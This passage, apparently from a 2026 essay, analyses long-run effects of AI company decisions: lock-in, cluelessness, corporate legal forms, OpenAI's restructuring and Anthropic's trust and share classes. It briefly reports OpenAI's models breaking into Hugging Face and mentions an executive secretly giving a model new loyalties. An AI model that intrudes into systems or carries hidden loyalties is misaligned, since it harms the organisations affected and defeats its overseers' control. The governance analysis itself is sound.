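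Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider whether such a system could stay the same. Keeping the information intact is the easier part. Suppose a computer stores each bit three times and uses the majority value. If each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of an error, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million, and more copies reduce the chance much further. Storing the data on several continents also protects it from earthquakes and fires.

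It is harder to keep a system's goals the same while it learns. The three authors suggest resetting systems often, having several versions vote on difficult decisions, and keeping systems away from situations that might change their values. They admit they can't rule out every source of drift, but conclude that an institution like this could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. An institution on Earth could even stop all economic and technological change to protect itself.

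However, this claim is only about what would be possible. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people would do it. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. But governments might agree to permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, and a stable ban might need many of the same tools. In *Weak Point in "Most Important Century": Lock-In*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case that this could be the most important century in history.

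A company could affect lock-in because it builds the AGI that enforces it and may choose the AGI's values. But if every leading company would choose the same values, or governments would overrule them all, any one company's choice would make almost no difference. Lock-in can also be good, as with a permanent guarantee of basic human rights, and a company that prevented such a guarantee would be doing harm.

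### Lasting shares of wealth and influence

If AI does most of the world's work, much of the income could go to whoever owns the AI. A company's decisions about who holds its shares, or what it does with its profits, might then determine who is rich for a long time. AI won't necessarily increase inequality, though. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that AI could speed up economic growth, and that poverty in developing countries has fallen with growth.

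Large fortunes don't normally last for thousands of years. Governments tax them, heirs divide them and thieves steal them. A distribution of wealth could last that long only if something made property much easier to keep than to take.

MacAskill thinks this might happen in space. A star system may be so hard to attack that whoever settles it first can keep it indefinitely. If settlers could claim whatever they reached, the most powerful groups at the time would get nearly everything, and if governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would. The race might also start early. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

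The weakest step is the assumption that defence will keep its advantage. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways around them. It is also unclear how much V depends on who owns what. A galaxy owned by a thousand kind people might be almost as good as one owned by everybody, but a single sadistic owner could make it much worse than an empty galaxy.

### Do the effects fade?

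A common objection is that the effects of present actions will fade over time. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared them to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, and G. E. Moore had suggested something similar in 1903. The objection seems right for most of what companies do. If a company introduces a useful feature in 2026, other companies will probably have copied or replaced it by 2036.

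But the comparison is wrong if taken literally. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them meet or have sex, and so which children they have. Those children do different things from the children who would otherwise have existed, and the differences multiply with every generation. The effects of helping the old lady don't shrink, but they become impossible to predict.

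The better version of the objection is therefore that *predictable* effects fade. History supports this, since empires, laws and religions have kept changing or disappearing. MacAskill replies that history could still settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it lands in a slot. Societies have changed because leaders died, children disagreed with their parents, people invented things and foreigners invaded. AGI might remove each of these causes. Minds could last indefinitely, designers could choose the values of new minds, inventors might eventually run out of important inventions, and one country or alliance could become too strong for anyone to challenge.

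The technology for permanent rule wouldn't have to exist at the start. Suppose a government is likely to stay in power for ten years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and continues to halve. The government then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance instead stayed the same in every period, however small it was, the government would eventually lose power.

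This reply only works if AGI arrives and someone uses it in this way. The evidence for that is an argument about future technology, while the evidence that effects fade comes from thousands of years of history. It therefore seems reasonable to start with a high reversal rate for anything a company does and lower it only if one of the four routes gives a specific reason. Even then, the estimate may depend on a small chance of an extremely long-lasting effect. This troubles Tarsney because such a calculation can favour a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit over nearly any ordinary good.

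### Can anyone tell help from harm?

A decision could also do huge and lasting harm. Greaves distinguishes two forms of this problem and calls the first "simple" cluelessness. Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that ignoring her would. Such possibilities cancel out in expected value, so Greaves thinks people can disregard them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction and argues that the problem is worse than she believes.

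"Complex" cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to expect each of two choices to be better in the long run, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population.

Many decisions at AI companies have this structure. Suppose a company that is ahead of its rivals considers delaying a powerful model by a year. The delay would give it time to find dangerous flaws, but it might also let a less careful company take the lead. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are not symmetrical, so the company can't assume that they cancel out.

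In the earlier example with a reversal rate of 0.000001, the expected effect was 2,000V. If there is a 55% chance that the decision helps and a 45% chance that it does equally great harm, that estimate is multiplied by 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1, and falls to 200V. At 50 to 50 it is zero, and at 45 to 55 it is −200V. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, even a 55% chance of helping gives −700V. A lower reversal rate would not make a zero or negative estimate positive, because it makes the harm last longer too.

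Perhaps nobody can defend a figure as precise as 55%. Greaves considers the view that, in such cases, a rational person should keep a range of probabilities. If anything from 45% to 55% is reasonable, the expected effect lies somewhere between −200V and 200V. On one rule she discusses, either option would then be permissible for the company, because neither is better across the whole range. On a stricter rule, neither option would be permissible, because each is worse somewhere in the range.

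One reply is that people have to choose anyway, so they should use their best estimate. Even the reduced figure of 200V is 5,000 times the 0.04V from the easily reversed outcome. But this reply assumes that the small lead of 55 over 45 reflects evidence, and a company that wanted to release a model could easily persuade itself that the odds were 55 to 45 in favour.

MacAskill replies that people who say they can't judge the far future usually make some judgements about it. Most would say a civilisation run by AI with accidental goals would be worse than one run by people. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. This shows that the sceptics are inconsistent, but they could become consistent by refusing to make either judgement.

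The arguments for and against a year's delay are fairly evenly balanced, but there is much less to be said for letting a model teach amateurs to make pathogens, or for letting one executive secretly give a model new loyalties. Preventing these also protects people alive today. When it is unclear whether a decision would help or harm the far future, a company can often choose the option that is easier to undo. A company that delays a release for three months can still release the model if the delay was a mistake, but it can't take back published weights.

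## The company's legal form and duties

Suppose an AI company is worth $800 billion, and its safety team estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its next model would lead to everyone's death. The board delays the release by three months so that engineers can remove the danger, which costs the company $2 billion in profit. With about eight billion people alive, the delay saves 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting future people. But it leaves shareholders financially worse off in expectation, because they could lose at most $800 billion in a catastrophe, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $80 million. The delay would make financial sense only if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 400.

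The company's legal form affects whether the board may delay anyway, and whether anyone could force a less careful board to do so.

### The ordinary corporation

A shareholder of an ordinary Delaware corporation could sue the directors for throwing away $2 billion, but would almost certainly lose. Under the business judgment rule, courts are reluctant to second-guess careful, disinterested directors. A judge won't consider whether the decision was wise unless the shareholder shows that the rule shouldn't apply, perhaps because most of the directors had a stake in a rival.

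The rule protects some odd decisions. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs complained that the club was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Wrigley allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would spoil the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case, partly because a worse neighbourhood might have hurt the club too. An AI company's board could give a much better reason for forgoing revenue to prevent a disaster, since a disaster would bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers.

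Directors are at greater legal risk if they openly reject profit as the company's purpose. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, let people post most advertisements free. Its controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted it to remain a community service even after their deaths. eBay, which owned 28.4% of the shares, had started a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinously expensive for anyone to buy more shares. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck it down. The judge held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not use such a defence to protect a policy of deliberately not maximising its economic value for shareholders. But eBay hadn't asked him to make Craigslist charge for its advertisements, so he did not decide whether directors may earn less through everyday business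 decisions.

The AI company's board would therefore be wise to record in its minutes that a catastrophe would ruin the company. The delay would be harder to defend if the board also recorded a wish to protect people in the year 3000 at the shareholders' expense.

The law is stricter when a company is for sale. Since *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors who decide to sell control of a company for cash have had to seek the best price. Suppose one bidder offers $900 billion and promises to keep the delay, and another offers $950 billion and plans to release the model at once. The directors would find it very hard to justify the lower bid. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in an Associated Press story that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties.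 He may have overstated the rule, since Delaware's courts have sometimes let a board refuse to sell at all.

Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that the law does not generally require directors to maximise shareholder value. Statutes let people form a company for any lawful purpose, charters rarely mention shareholder value, and the business judgment rule protects directors who pursue other goals. She also doubted that shareholders have a single interest. Someone who owns shares through a pension fund also breathes the air and pays taxes, so she may not want one company to profit by harming everyone else. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, argued instead in a 2015 essay that directors may help other people only as a means to the shareholders' welfare.

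Strine's view fits *eBay v. Newmark* better, while Stout's describes what directors can usually do without being held liable. The board that delays its model should win on either view, but so should a board that reads the same warning and releases the model, provided it considered the matter carefully. Apart from a narrow duty to monitor whether the company obeys the law, fiduciary duties barely help a shareholder who wants more caution, and they don't help people who own no shares.

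### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors may put safety ahead of profit without disguising it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance three things:

- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit, or benefits, named in the company's charter.

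The statute does not assign weights to these considerations. A board could easily defend spending $2 billion to save an expected 800,000 lives. It could probably also defend releasing the model by pointing to diseases the model might help cure. When selling the company, it could accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. Gadinis thinks the legal form exists to deal with this situation.

Directors are protected in two ways if someone challenges how they balanced the three interests. First, they satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if they were informed, had no conflicting interest, and didn't make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict, so a director with $1 billion in the company's stock can still count as disinterested. Second, unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without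 a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of personal liability. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so directors without a conflict could neglect the public benefit completely and probably owe no damages.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own a minimum stake. If the shares aren't listed on a national stock exchange, the people suing must together own at least 2% of them, which is $16 billion worth in the $800 billion company. If the shares are listed, $2 million worth is enough, or 2% if that is less. According to the textbook on H2O, an online casebook site, Delaware has no such minimum for shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation.

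Future people might well count among those whom the company materially affects, and a charter could name their welfare as its public benefit. However, under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. Members of the public, living or not yet born, can't sue over how directors balance the interests involved. A charity that cared about future people could buy $2 million of shares in a listed PBC and sue as a shareholder, but it would generally need to have bought them before the decision it objected to. The court would then judge that decision by the same lenient standard that applies in any other shareholder's suit.

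The statute also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report has to give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses the standards, so it could measure the company's contribution to humanity by the number of free accounts given to schools and leave out the delayed model. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

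Little is known about how large PBCs behave under pressure. The listed ones include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Boston 25 News describes all the listed PBCs as much smaller than OpenAI or its rival Anthropic, which is also a PBC. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said in the same story that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

### The nonprofit

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders who could sue its board over the lost $2 billion. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. If that purpose is to make AI safe for humanity, delaying a dangerous model is close to what the law requires of them.

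The state's attorney general can enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which arguably includes people not yet born. If so, a nonprofit is the only one of these forms that could let a public official go to court on their behalf. California's attorney general has similar powers over charities that operate or hold assets there, even those formed in another state.

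This protection is still modest. Living voters elect both attorneys general, who have many other charities to supervise and may not hear about a dangerous model until after its release. Courts also give nonprofit directors broad discretion, so an attorney general would probably need to show that the directors disregarded the mission, not merely that they misjudged a risk.

A nonprofit's larger difficulty is raising money. It can accept gifts and borrow, but it can't sell shares in its future profits, and training the most capable models costs billions of dollars. OpenAI responded by creating a for-profit subsidiary.

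### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit controlled the new company, but its activities shrank. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions. Its control proved fragile in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

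In 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions", but by then the company had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

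OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025, turning the business into a public benefit corporation and removing the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

Whether the Foundation gained from this exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that investors and employees had capped claims totaling $1 trillion, which had to be paid first. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the cap, whereas its 26% stake gives it $260 billion. If the company were worth $100 trillion, the Foundation would have received $99 trillion under the cap but gets only $26 trillion from its stake. The cap therefore mattered most if OpenAI became extremely valuable,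 which is also when a few people's ownership of AI could give them lasting power over everyone else.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). As long as the Foundation keeps its special Class N shares, it alone can appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, although the memorandum doesn't make that power exclusive. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that carry a vote on directors. These powers don't depend on the Foundation's 26% stake.

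The most unusual condition requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, not the shareholders' financial interests. Delaware lets founders depart from the usual role of the board, and the charter uses this freedom to replace the statute's three-way balance with a single consideration. If OpenAI's directors faced the $2 billion delay, they could not consider the $2 billion as a loss to shareholders.

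Directors could still take money into account by arguing that the mission needs it, because a poorer OpenAI would fall behind a less careful rival. The rule also depends on what counts as a safety and security matter, and OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC also had to give the committee, by contract, an effective right to approve its safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

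The attorneys general kept some power. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. Bonta's office can hire experts to examine such a plan at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the office time to go to court, but not a veto. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so a worried member of the public would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

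Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics from two advocacy organisations, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. But Kolter didn't say how long the delays lasted or how much they cost, so the decisions to delay might have been much easier than giving up $2 billion.

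The same critics found several reasons for doubt. As of September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the Foundation, but had not yet named one. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that it had its own staff. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had told the committee about earlier security failures before OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July. Much of this argument rests on a lack of public information, and it comes from people who opposed the restructuring. They were not uniformly hostile, though. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) judged the final deal contrary to the charitable mission but substantially better than the original plan.

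### The Foundation's money and the planned listing

The New York Times, which had obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had become the largest American charity by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report at length. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion. These consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025.

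This fortune creates a conflict that the original nonprofit didn't have. If a three-month delay took $2 billion off OpenAI's value, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $520 million, more than 12 times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors could honestly believe that the money would do more good in medical research than the delay would do for safety. The rule on considering only the mission does not settle this, because curing diseases also benefits humanity.

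OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026, when investors valued it at about $852 billion (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). It then postponed the sale. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*, 2026). By December the listing was expected in the first half of that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

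A stock market listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue over how the PBC balances profit against its public benefit. At OpenAI's value of $852 billion, they now need to hold about $17 billion of stock between them to sue, but after a listing they would need only $2 million. This would help shareholders who want more profit as well as those who want more caution. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive the listing.

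### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original purpose, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves. Musk had helped found the nonprofit and, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), had given it $38 million. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that Musk, who had since founded the rival xAI, was trying to sabotage a competitor.

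On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found the claims out of time, so neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

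Musk's competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, as are OpenAI's counterclaims, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August 2026. The judge has expressed doubts about the competition claims and appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute. Musk announced that he would appeal against the May decision and asked for a separate final judgment so that he could do so immediately. When the commentary was written, the judge hadn't granted one and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal. xAI has filed an appeal, but in a different case, about trade secrets.

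The outcome leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers of OpenAI's mission. It also shows how limitation periods can keep courts from protecting future people. A change in a company's structure might do its greatest harm decades later, long after the deadline for challenging it.

Another state, Florida, has already sued OpenAI, but over a near-term matter. Its attorney general alleges that the company has not done enough to protect minors, according to Not For Private Gain.

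### One decision under four forms

Each form would let the board delay its model, but they differ in who could object if it went ahead with the release.

| Legal form | Who could sue over the delay? | Who could sue over a release? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Any shareholder | Any shareholder | The board wins both cases |
| PBC | Shareholders with a large enough holding | The same shareholders | The board wins both cases |
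| Nonprofit | The attorney general, who would have little reason to | The attorney general | The delay stands; the release might not if the directors ignored the mission |
| Nonprofit controlling a PBC, as at OpenAI | The PBC's shareholders with a large enough holding | The same shareholders, or an attorney general | The delay stands; the release is hard to defend if the directors put profit first |

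These predictions apply only to careful boards with no conflict of interest. A director who delayed a model to help a rival in which she owned shares would be in legal trouble under any of these company forms.

Under the last arrangement, OpenAI's safety committee could stop the release without suing anyone. This advantage, which the table doesn't show, matters because a court might take months to hear a case and a company can publish a model in an afternoon. But if the committee approved the release, an outsider who challenged it would have to prove that directors who talked about the mission were really thinking about money, which would be very difficult unless someone had written this down.

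### Strine on earlier hazardous products

Legal forms also affect who bears the losses when a company misjudges a risk. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) compares AI with tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded petrol and PFAS (a group of industrial chemicals), all of which companies sold for profit, causing great harm. He rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims.

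Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year for 20 years and pays it all to its shareholders. In the twenty-first year, its customers prove that the product has done $300 billion of damage, but the company has only $50 billion left. The customers are left with $250 billion of uncompensated damage, and the shareholders normally keep the $200 billion they received. The prospect of lawsuits would have given the shareholders only a weak reason to elect more careful directors.

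Strine would therefore make companies strictly liable, at least at first, for harm caused by their AI. A victim would not have to prove carelessness, and a company could not excuse itself by saying it didn't understand its system. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, the liability would pass up the chain of owners, as a last resort to individual investors. He also wants boards to stop paying employees for sales alone, and to have a committee for their industry's main risks instead of leaving all risks to the audit committee.

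He doesn't expect these internal reforms to be enough. Large investors press companies for quick returns, and companies spend money to weaken the rules that bind them. He compares this to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players start to foul by the second half. He chose his historical cases because they went badly, so they can't show how often companies mishandle new technology. But they do show that ordinary fiduciary duties, which applied throughout, did not reliably prevent such mishandling.

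Strict liability would help most with harms that are large but that the company can still afford to pay for. If an AI system caused $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $800 billion could pay for only 8% of it. Strine also proposes requiring companies to show, from experience, that their AI is safer and more reliable than human decisions alone. This requirement would apply before any harm occurred, but experience can't provide much evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

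## Who controls the board and the executives

An AI company's directors may have the legal right to delay a dangerous model and still be unable to do it. Someone else might have the votes to replace them first. The engineers might walk out, or an investor might withhold the next payment.

### Formal rights and practical power

Control rights determine who may elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Practical power is the ability to make people regret using those rights. Suppose a board dismisses its chief executive, and within a week 900 of the company's 1,000 engineers follow her to a rival. The dismissal is still valid, but the directors now control a company that has a large computing bill and nobody left who can improve its model.

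Investors can have this kind of power without votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a model and missed a target, it could lose Google's money as well as the sales. Amazon has accepted a 12% cap on its stake.

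Suppliers of chips and computing matter for similar reasons. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes help Anthropic pay for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $64.6 billion. Anthropic is not short of money now. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (Legal 500, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times as much. Anthropic therefore could not stop selling for long.

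Employees have the simplest form of practical power, since they can resign. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the right to do so, because the nonprofit's directors could remove the chief executive by majority vote. Investors in the for-profit subsidiary elected none of these directors. As TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains, the directors also had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders.

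Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. But it supplied OpenAI's computers and had money to hire people. It offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return.

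According to TIME, the employees held valuable equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and Altman's dismissal seemed likely to destroy that value. Many may also have admired him or distrusted a board that had explained so little.

By late Tuesday, Altman had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The directors could have refused, since neither Microsoft nor the staff could legally overrule them. But if the staff had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company, while the same people continued the work at an ordinary corporation with no comparable mission. So even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred to compromise.

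The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI and found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

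This makes the crisis an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project. Directors with proof of a hidden safety failure might have kept many of the staff by showing it to them. But a future board may have only a worrying test result that its own engineers dispute, and may have to act before it can persuade them. The crisis also suggests that employees are an unreliable check on executives. Google's workers pressed for more caution over Project Maven, but most of OpenAI's workers used their power to restore the chief executive.

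### Anthropic's five classes of shares

After the crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it could not. Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, had chosen a different structure. That structure became more complicated before the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

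Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. The filing contains the prospectus for the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
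| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes the directors who form a majority | No |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. The founders' share always carries 50.1% of the general votes, however many new Class A shares the company issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can therefore decide how that share is voted. The seven include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

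The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these give each founder 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. Together with the Class F share, the seven founders have about 61% of the vote if they all agree. Their economic stake is much smaller. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders' 1.67 billion shares and options are about 10%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all did, they would own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general votes.

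The trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In October 2026 one seat was empty. The others belonged to Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The trust's power grew in stages after 2023, as its founders had planned. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed a majority of the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's account of the company's charter, reports that Jay Kreps, another trust-appointed director, resigned in May 2026. That ended the majority, leaving three trust-appointed directors out of six, and the seat was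 still empty in early October.

The Associated Press story on Boston 25 News describes the trust's control of the listed company's board more precisely than the many descriptions that say the trust controls four of the seven seats.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can remove the director |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| One | The trust, if the board's nominating committee consents | The trust, if the committee consents |
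| Three | Shareholders in a general vote, which the founders can decide | The same shareholders |

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder can elect most of the board. According to a Reuters report published by KSL, the trust's power qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, and Anthropic is using it to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's formal majority therefore helps Amodei, a founder, hold a check on the trust's fourth seat.

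The founders' share was a late addition. Legal 500 compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first confidential draft had no Class F share and left control of the board with the trust. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), the company asked shareholders that September to approve the founders' new powers, which it modelled on those at the data company Palantir.

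### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

The failsafe was not in Anthropic's charter. In early October 2026, loops found that the charter let stockholders convert the trust's shares into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The writer inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

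Mowshowitz reads the later prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would fit an earlier report, carried by Business Standard, that employees would receive tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The summary on the prospectus's cover supports this reading only loosely. It says that employees vote on "certain limited matters" and that the trust "generally" has its power, which implies exceptions, but it doesn't link those exceptions to the employees' vote.

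The founders apparently can't abolish the trust's powers with their 50.1% alone, because that share counts only in general votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment, and Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. Founders and employees together could plausibly override the trust, but Mowshowitz's claim is one commentator's reading and doesn't establish how large a majority of employees would be needed.

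If he is right, the employees' consent could be a safeguard in some cases. They know more about the models than public shareholders do, and they might refuse to help founders who were obviously reckless. But they would be less likely to defend the trust if it had just stopped a product that the value of their own shares depended on, which would put them in much the same position as OpenAI's employees in 2023.

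### The trust against the founders

Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees think could teach an amateur to make a pathogen. The trustees have no vote on the release. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can only choose directors, who must decide for themselves because they owe their duties to the company, not to whoever elected them.

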